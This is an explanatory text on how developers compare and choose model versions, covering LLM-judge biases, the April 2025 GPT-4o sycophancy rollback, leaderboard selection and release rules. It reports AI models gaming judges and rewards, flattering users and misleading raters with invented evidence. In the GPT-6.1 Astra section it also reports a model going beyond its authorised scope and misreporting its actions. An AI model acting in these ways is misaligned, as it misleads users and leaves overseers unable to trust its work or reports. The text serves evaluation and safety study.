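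A judge may also favour its own style. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the team thought the data too limited to settle the question. This bias is easy to confuse with others, such as position bias. On 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A, which it had also written, so its choices could reflect either bias.

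One explanation is that judges prefer text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work supporting this idea and tests it on multiple-choice answers in different languages. Most judges favoured English answers, but predictability explained only part of the preference, since language still affected the verdict when two answers were equally predictable.

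Familiarity matters for RLHF because training can move a policy's style towards the judge's. A later checkpoint may then win more often only because its writing has become more like the judge's.

### Answers that win without answering

Language-model judges can fail in ways that no person would. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "model" that gives the same text whatever the user asks. People would presumably have given it no wins, but with a text crafted to confuse the judge, it achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, when the best verified entry had 57.5%. It also scored highly on two other automatic benchmarks.

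The length correction made this worse. The fixed text won 76.9% of comparisons before the correction, and the correction raised that figure as if being short had counted against the text.

Fixed texts of simple self-praise won less than 1% of the time. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that judges deciding whether an answer is correct can accept nearly empty ones. Punctuation alone misled GPT-4o in up to 35% of cases.

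The researchers in 2024 searched for their text deliberately, but reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores well. If the judge, or something like it, supplies the reward, training may find such a fault without anyone intending it, so the problem can matter even to a developer comparing honest checkpoints. Reading even 20 of the winning outputs would expose a fixed or empty answer, so it is worth doing before believing a very high win rate.

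### When the judge shares the reward model's faults

A language model judge can share errors with the reward model, just as a second reward model can. The reward and the win rate then rise together, so the win rate is no longer an independent check on the reward.

The simplest case is using the same judge for training and evaluation. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained a policy on a judge's scores and used the same judge on held-out examples, where the scores also rose. The rise is evidence against overfitting to the training prompts, but not against over-optimisation of the judge's scores. The researchers say they don't yet have independent measurements of agreement with people.

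*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows that training a model with a language model as judge can increase the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Gemma-3-12B was both the policy and the judge in five training runs on school maths problems with known answers. In three of them, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that were correct didn't measurably change. The judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75–82% afterwards.

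Much of the problem came from showing the judge an answer before it had worked out its own. Another judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted over 60% of the wrong answers when it saw them first, but 1% or fewer when it had to commit to its own solution beforehand. This remedy suits maths, but a task like writing a polite email has no single solution for the judge to work out first.

A separate, stronger judge isn't necessarily independent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, score a collection of outputs, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies against the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results.

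Policies trained against judges that scored outputs without reasoning first over-optimised in the usual way, and the gold judge detected this. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring did very well with the gold judge. But when the team read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to exploit a fault shared by the small judges and the gold judge. The judges rated the outputs highly even though they didn't do what the user had asked.

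GPT-4.1, the judge in the automatic benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, had the same fault. On the benchmark's creative writing part, one of these policies beat its opponent about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models, though it had only 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 may share the fault with gpt-oss-120b partly because both come from OpenAI. A developer tracking the reward and the win rate would have seen both rise and concluded that training was going well.

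A judge's faults can also pass to the policy through the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a judge evaluates a model trained on data generated by the judge or a closely related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers, and had the three original models judge the students against one another.

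The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average over both teachers. Suppose student A beats student B 60% of the time when teacher A judges and 40% of the time when teacher B does. Student A's average is 50%, and 60% exceeds that by a fifth, so if student B benefits equally from its own teacher, the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 38% for the same student. For GPT-4o and LLaMA it was about zero, so leakage isn't inevitable. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the source of the data:

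| Relation of the judge to the data source | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source was itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different model, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but it supplied only preference labels | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to RLHF, because the students began with human-written training data and the related model only chose between pairs of outputs for DPO. The smaller score is reassuring, but it comes from a single pair of models, and 5% is still enough to change the order of two close checkpoints. A long reinforcement learning run against a reward model trained on labels from a related model could also make the effect larger, which this experiment didn't test.

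The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students, so they weren't favouring them deliberately. But a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so they had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it by nearly as much. Adding a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt didn't help. Adjusting its verdicts with a held-out set of examples reduced a measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

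The description of an experiment often shows how the judge is related to the reward. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, GPT-5 wrote the scoring criteria and a Qwen3.5 model applied them during training. GPT-5.5 and a larger Qwen3.5 model were two of the four model judges. Counting ties as half a win, the trained policy's win rate was 72.7% with GPT-5.5 as judge, 73.7% with the larger Qwen3.5 model, 72.0% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 70.0% with GLM-4.7. Leakage would produce higher rates from the related judges, as seen here, but the gaps are too small to establish it. The two judges from other families and all three people also preferred the trained policy, so its lead doesn't depend on the related judges.

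## When is the preferred version not the one to keep?

When careful human raters clearly prefer the new version across many prompts, the developer learns which outputs people like after a short look. But people can like an answer that is false, unsafe or flattering, and collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely. The developer therefore needs other kinds of evidence before deciding which version to keep.

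### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists flattery and worse habits, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

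During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores outputs on several things, including whether they are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and weights each score. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

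Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives the candid answer 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. With one new signal at a weight of 20%, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.66, so a developer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. With both at 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

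OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

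The user trial compared versions using thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Its results were favourable, but some expert testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because of the trial, and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial was also a weak check on the training because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes counted in both. If users reward responses that agree with them, the training and the trial will both favour such responses. A win rate is a weak check for the same reason when the judge model also supplied the reward.

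*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A vote on one reply can't measure those changes. For example, reassurance may be welcome the first time a user raises a worry but harmful by the thirtieth conversation about it.

Users eventually helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the full release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Wider use had revealed within days what a small trial with no test for this fault had missed.

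OpenAI then changed its release process. The safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, and the company had used its results on hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

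### Wrong answers that people accept

Readers can spot flattery if they look for it, but they may be unable to spot an error in a subject they don't know. A policy rewarded for convincing people could therefore improve its score by making its errors harder to find.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (a different team from Wen, Lou and colleagues, who studied reward model accuracy) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained policies to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and to solve programming problems from the APPS dataset, both of which have known answers. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct.

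After RLHF, people accepted more outputs as correct, although the outputs were not correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 points on programming problems. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

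A 24-percentage-point increase in how often people accept wrong answers can make a new version look much better even if it is no more accurate. Suppose two versions each answer half of the questions correctly, and people accept 70% of the correct answers from both. If people accept 40% of the older version's wrong answers and 64% of the newer version's, overall approval rises from 55% to 67%.

How often ordinary RLHF has this effect is disputed. A 2025 critique on the forum LessWrong reported serious bugs in the experiment's code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing them in one of the experiments, the critics found no evidence for the original claim. However, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar rise in accepted errors when the judge was a language model instead of a person. The original percentages are therefore a poor guide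 to what a developer should expect, but the possibility is serious enough to check for, which takes little effort when the right answers are known.

Raters would presumably catch more errors if they could spend an hour on each passage, but few developers can pay for that across thousands of pairs. It is more practical to give raters the correct answer or the results of running the program, so that they don't have to find every error themselves.

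### Picking a version to top a leaderboard

Developers also compare versions on public leaderboards, where a high rank brings publicity. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena, the best known of these, let a handful of companies test several versions privately before a release and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

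When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many versions, such as checkpoints, part of the winning score is due to luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release can correct this if the public rating excludes the votes used to pick the winner.

Collecting new votes won't correct for voters' taste. The favourite among 27 versions will tend to be the one that best suits Arena's visitors, who may like longer answers, more formatting or a livelier tone. The same visitors would prefer it again, but it may be no better in any other way.

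Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model, enough for second place, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard. The drop shows that Arena's visitors liked the experimental version much more, but not that it was more accurate or more capable. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and they changed their rules.

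The operators rejected the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They argued that their policy on private testing was public, that it isn't unfair if one company chooses to submit more versions than another, and that private testing helps developers learn which version people prefer. They also disputed some of the paper's figures and its simulation of the effect.

That reply is a reasonable defence of private testing, which is much the same as comparing checkpoints before choosing one. But it doesn't help readers who see only the winning score and don't know how many versions were tested. Publishing that number, and basing the public rating only on votes cast after the version was chosen, would correct for most of the luck. Readers would still need other tests to tell whether the winner is better or just more likeable.

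Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. A company that trains on this data can fit its models more closely to Arena visitors' preferences. The measure of progress then overlaps with the training signal, as it did with the thumbs votes in GPT-4o's trial.

### A 55% win rate that hides a loss

Even when raters judge well, an overall win rate can hide a serious loss on one kind of prompt. In this invented example, raters compare a new version with the current one on 1,000 prompts, and the tester checks the answers separately wherever a correct answer exists:

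| Type of prompt | Prompts | New version's win rate | Correct answers, current version | Correct answers, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 400 | 60% | n/a | n/a |
| General questions | 300 | 58% | 84% | 84% |
| Coding | 200 | 50.5% | 70% | 74% |
| Medical and legal questions | 100 | 35% | 88% | 79% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **55%** | | |

The new version's overall win rate is more than three standard errors above 50%, so people do prefer it on this mixture of prompts. But they prefer the current version on medical and legal questions, where the new version's win rate is three standard errors below 50%. Chance would produce a gap this large in at least one of four types of prompt only about 1% of the time.

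Counting correct answers adds information that the win rates lack. People like the new version's replies to general questions much better, but those replies are no more accurate. On coding, people barely prefer the new version, although it solves more problems.

The drop from 88% to 79% also understates how much changed on medical and legal questions. If the new version gets 4 questions right that the current one got wrong, it must get 13 wrong that the current one got right. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of how teams manage reinforcement learning runs, cites work by Harmon and colleagues that counts such losses separately from the gains. Harmon and colleagues found that an overall accuracy score can hide how much a model has forgotten.

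If the developer considers it unacceptable for better emails to make up for worse medical advice, the rule should set a separate minimum for the medical and legal questions. Giving those questions more weight in the average wouldn't solve the problem. The new version wins 57.2% of comparisons on the other 900 prompts, so the medical and legal questions would need nearly a third of the total weight to bring the overall figure down to 50%. With any smaller weight, the new version would still win overall.

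Testing whether a new version meets a minimum win rate on one kind of prompt takes enough prompts of that kind. If two versions are equally good on medical questions, confirming that the new one's true win rate isn't below 45% takes about 780 medical prompts, the same number needed to detect a true win rate of 55%. A rare but very important kind of prompt therefore needs far more test prompts than its share of ordinary use would suggest.

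Checking too many types of prompt creates false alarms. If a developer splits the prompts into 20 types and the two versions are equally good on all of them, the new version has a 40% chance of appearing to lose significantly on at least one. The developer should name a few critical types beforehand and use new prompts to retest any surprising loss on the others.

*Agaram 2.5B* breaks down a comparison of this kind by script. It compares a Tamil model with a version of Google's Gemma 4 that the same team fine-tuned on its own earlier data. A judge model rated 34 of the adapted Gemma's 50 everyday replies usable, against 25 for Agaram. The counts were 18 and 12 on the 20 prompts in Tamil script, and 16 and 13 on the 30 in Tanglish, which is Tamil typed in Latin letters and often mixed with English. The Tamil-script prompts therefore account for two-thirds of the gap, though they make up only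 two-fifths of the set. With so few prompts this is only a hint, but it shows the team where to collect more.

### Tests that a version has to pass

Some behaviour is unacceptable even if it is rare, and ordinary comparisons are bad at finding it. If a version does something dangerous on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 200 random prompts has an 82% chance of missing it. If the behaviour does turn up, it counts as one loss among 200 verdicts, and a win on any other prompt, such as for a slightly better email, cancels it out.

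Safety tests therefore use prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour, and the developer requires a particular result on them instead of averaging it with other results. Even if a version passes all 300 of a set of independent tests, its true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With hundreds of millions of users, even a much lower rate could mean many failures a day.

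The tests should cover more than harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues use the term "risk auditing" for checks on what a rising score can conceal. In one experiment they describe, a penalty on length left accuracy largely intact, but the model less often disclosed hints that had influenced its answers. In another, models that had learned to exploit their rewards while coding also misbehaved in other settings, including by attempting sabotage. Raters reading two finished outputs would be unlikely to notice either problem.

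Tools for this work lag behind tools for measuring progress. Of the 14 training frameworks that the survey reviewed, 13 had some mechanism for testing capabilities, 5 had one for choosing which version to accept, and none had one for auditing risks.

Developers can also end up tuning a model to a required test. The Agaram team wrote three rounds of training data in response to failures on its own test prompts. The model improved on some of those prompts, but on 50 everyday prompts that had not influenced training, it gave about 22 usable replies, up from 21 before the three rounds. The team therefore recorded which test sets had influenced the training data or the choice of checkpoint, and treated only the remaining sets as independent evidence.

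Any list of tests will also miss new kinds of failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI found the failures during limited internal use, paused access, and built new tests from them before restoring access. Developers should therefore keep the previous version ready to use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and continue monitoring the new one after accepting it.

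### Fixing the rule in advance

The developer should write the rule before seeing any results, as the Agaram team did. Here is one for the invented example:

| Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate with a 95% interval above 50% | 55% (52–58%) | Yes |
| Medical and legal win rate with an interval above 45% | 35% (26–44%) | No |
| At least as many correct medical and legal answers | 79, down from 88 | No |
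| No failures on 300 safety tests | None | Yes |

Under this rule the developer keeps the current version, despite the 55% win rate. The results still show what to fix in the new version. The developer could also send medical and legal questions to the current version and everything else to the new one, but would then have to test how reliably the system sorts the questions.

Zhang and colleagues call this stage "version acceptance" and divide it into two kinds of decision. "Checkpoint selection" means choosing among the saved models from one run, where the latest may not be the best. "Change acceptance" means deciding whether a proposed change should replace what is already in use. For change acceptance, they describe systems that test a limited change against the current version, keep the supporting evidence and record how to undo the change. In one system, the researchers hold the model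 fixed while they test new instructions and tools around it, so they know what caused any improvement.

One method in the survey ranks checkpoints by their average training reward on difficult examples, which avoids the need for a separate test. This may work well if the reward is a reliable check of correctness. With an ordinary reward model, it could favour the checkpoint that exploits the model's errors most, which is the problem that makes comparisons necessary.

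#### Agaram's release against its own rule

The Agaram team's rule, described earlier, required a clear win over two opponents on 100 sealed prompts. One was the model that the public had tried in a four-day preview, and the other came from a training run that had made three passes over earlier data. The judge model's verdicts produced these results:

| Opponent | Net preference for the new model | 95% interval | Equivalent win rate |
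|---|---|---|---|
| Preview model | +30 | +14.5 to +45.0 | 65% |
| Three-pass model | +3 | −12.5 to +18.5 | 51.5% |

The new model needed at least +10 against each opponent, so it failed the rule. The team released it anyway in October 2026 and disclosed this in its report, along with four other departures from its plans. One was using 100 sealed prompts instead of 200. More prompts would have narrowed the intervals, but a result of +3 would still have missed the threshold.

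The team had also waived a required test. Under its selection rule, a checkpoint had to pass every question about the model's identity, but no checkpoint met all of the rule's conditions. The released model failed one identity question by accepting a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma.

The decision is defensible because the new model clearly beat the one that the public had already tried, and the three-pass model had been weaker at translating English into Tamil. The rule was probably too strict, since it required a clear win over a model that the team had other reasons to reject. Requiring the new model to be no worse in conversation and better at translation would have fitted the decision more closely. Even then, the interval extends down to −12.5, so the new model could be somewhat worse in conversation.

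Publishing the original rule lets readers judge this for themselves. If the team had dropped the second opponent without saying so, the +30 result would have looked like a complete success.

The preference for the new model also overstated its improvement. On 50 everyday prompts, the judge rated 25 of the new model's replies usable and 24 of the preview model's, although a test this small could miss a modest difference. Of the 74 individual verdicts of "unusable" on the new model's replies, 61 cited a factual error. The developers suggest that the extra training changed the model's way of answering more than its knowledge.

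#### Leaving room for judgement

A release rule fixed in advance can miss problems it doesn't test for. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so such a rule would probably have let the GPT-4o update through, while the testers' vague unease turned out to be important. Unplanned evidence should therefore be able to stop a release that meets the rule, but not to justify one that fails it. OpenAI's 2025 commitment to let testers' judgement block a launch is consistent with this. Agaram was released on unplanned evidence despite failing its rule, though this was done openly and for a small research model.

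### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026, OpenAI's required tests covered behaviour that ordinary users might never see. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an evaluation of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend) that can block a model even from internal use. The company also reran attacks that had worked in earlier testing to make sure the new model resisted them.

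On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that it was expected to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI based its decision to shelve its newest model on comparisons with an earlier version that measured conduct instead of preference. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its actions. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it went beyond its instructions without asking for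 further directions.

According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Raters comparing finished work could easily have preferred this model, because persistence tends to get more work finished and the result alone doesn't show whether the model exceeded its permissions. If the model also misreports what it did, the tester has to inspect a record of its actions instead of asking it for an account.

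In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and despite its testers' doubts it released an update that users liked. In 2026, it held a model back because of poor results on deception and unauthorised behaviour. But the company was under unusual pressure at the time, because it had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and a week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models. It is therefore hard to know whether the same results would have stopped a release without that pressure.

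Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Agaram's release shows that a developer that writes its own rule can also waive it. Publishing the rule and the exceptions may be enough for a small Tamil chatbot, but if a model can act on other people's computers, an outside body with access to the test results would be better placed to hold the developer to its rule.
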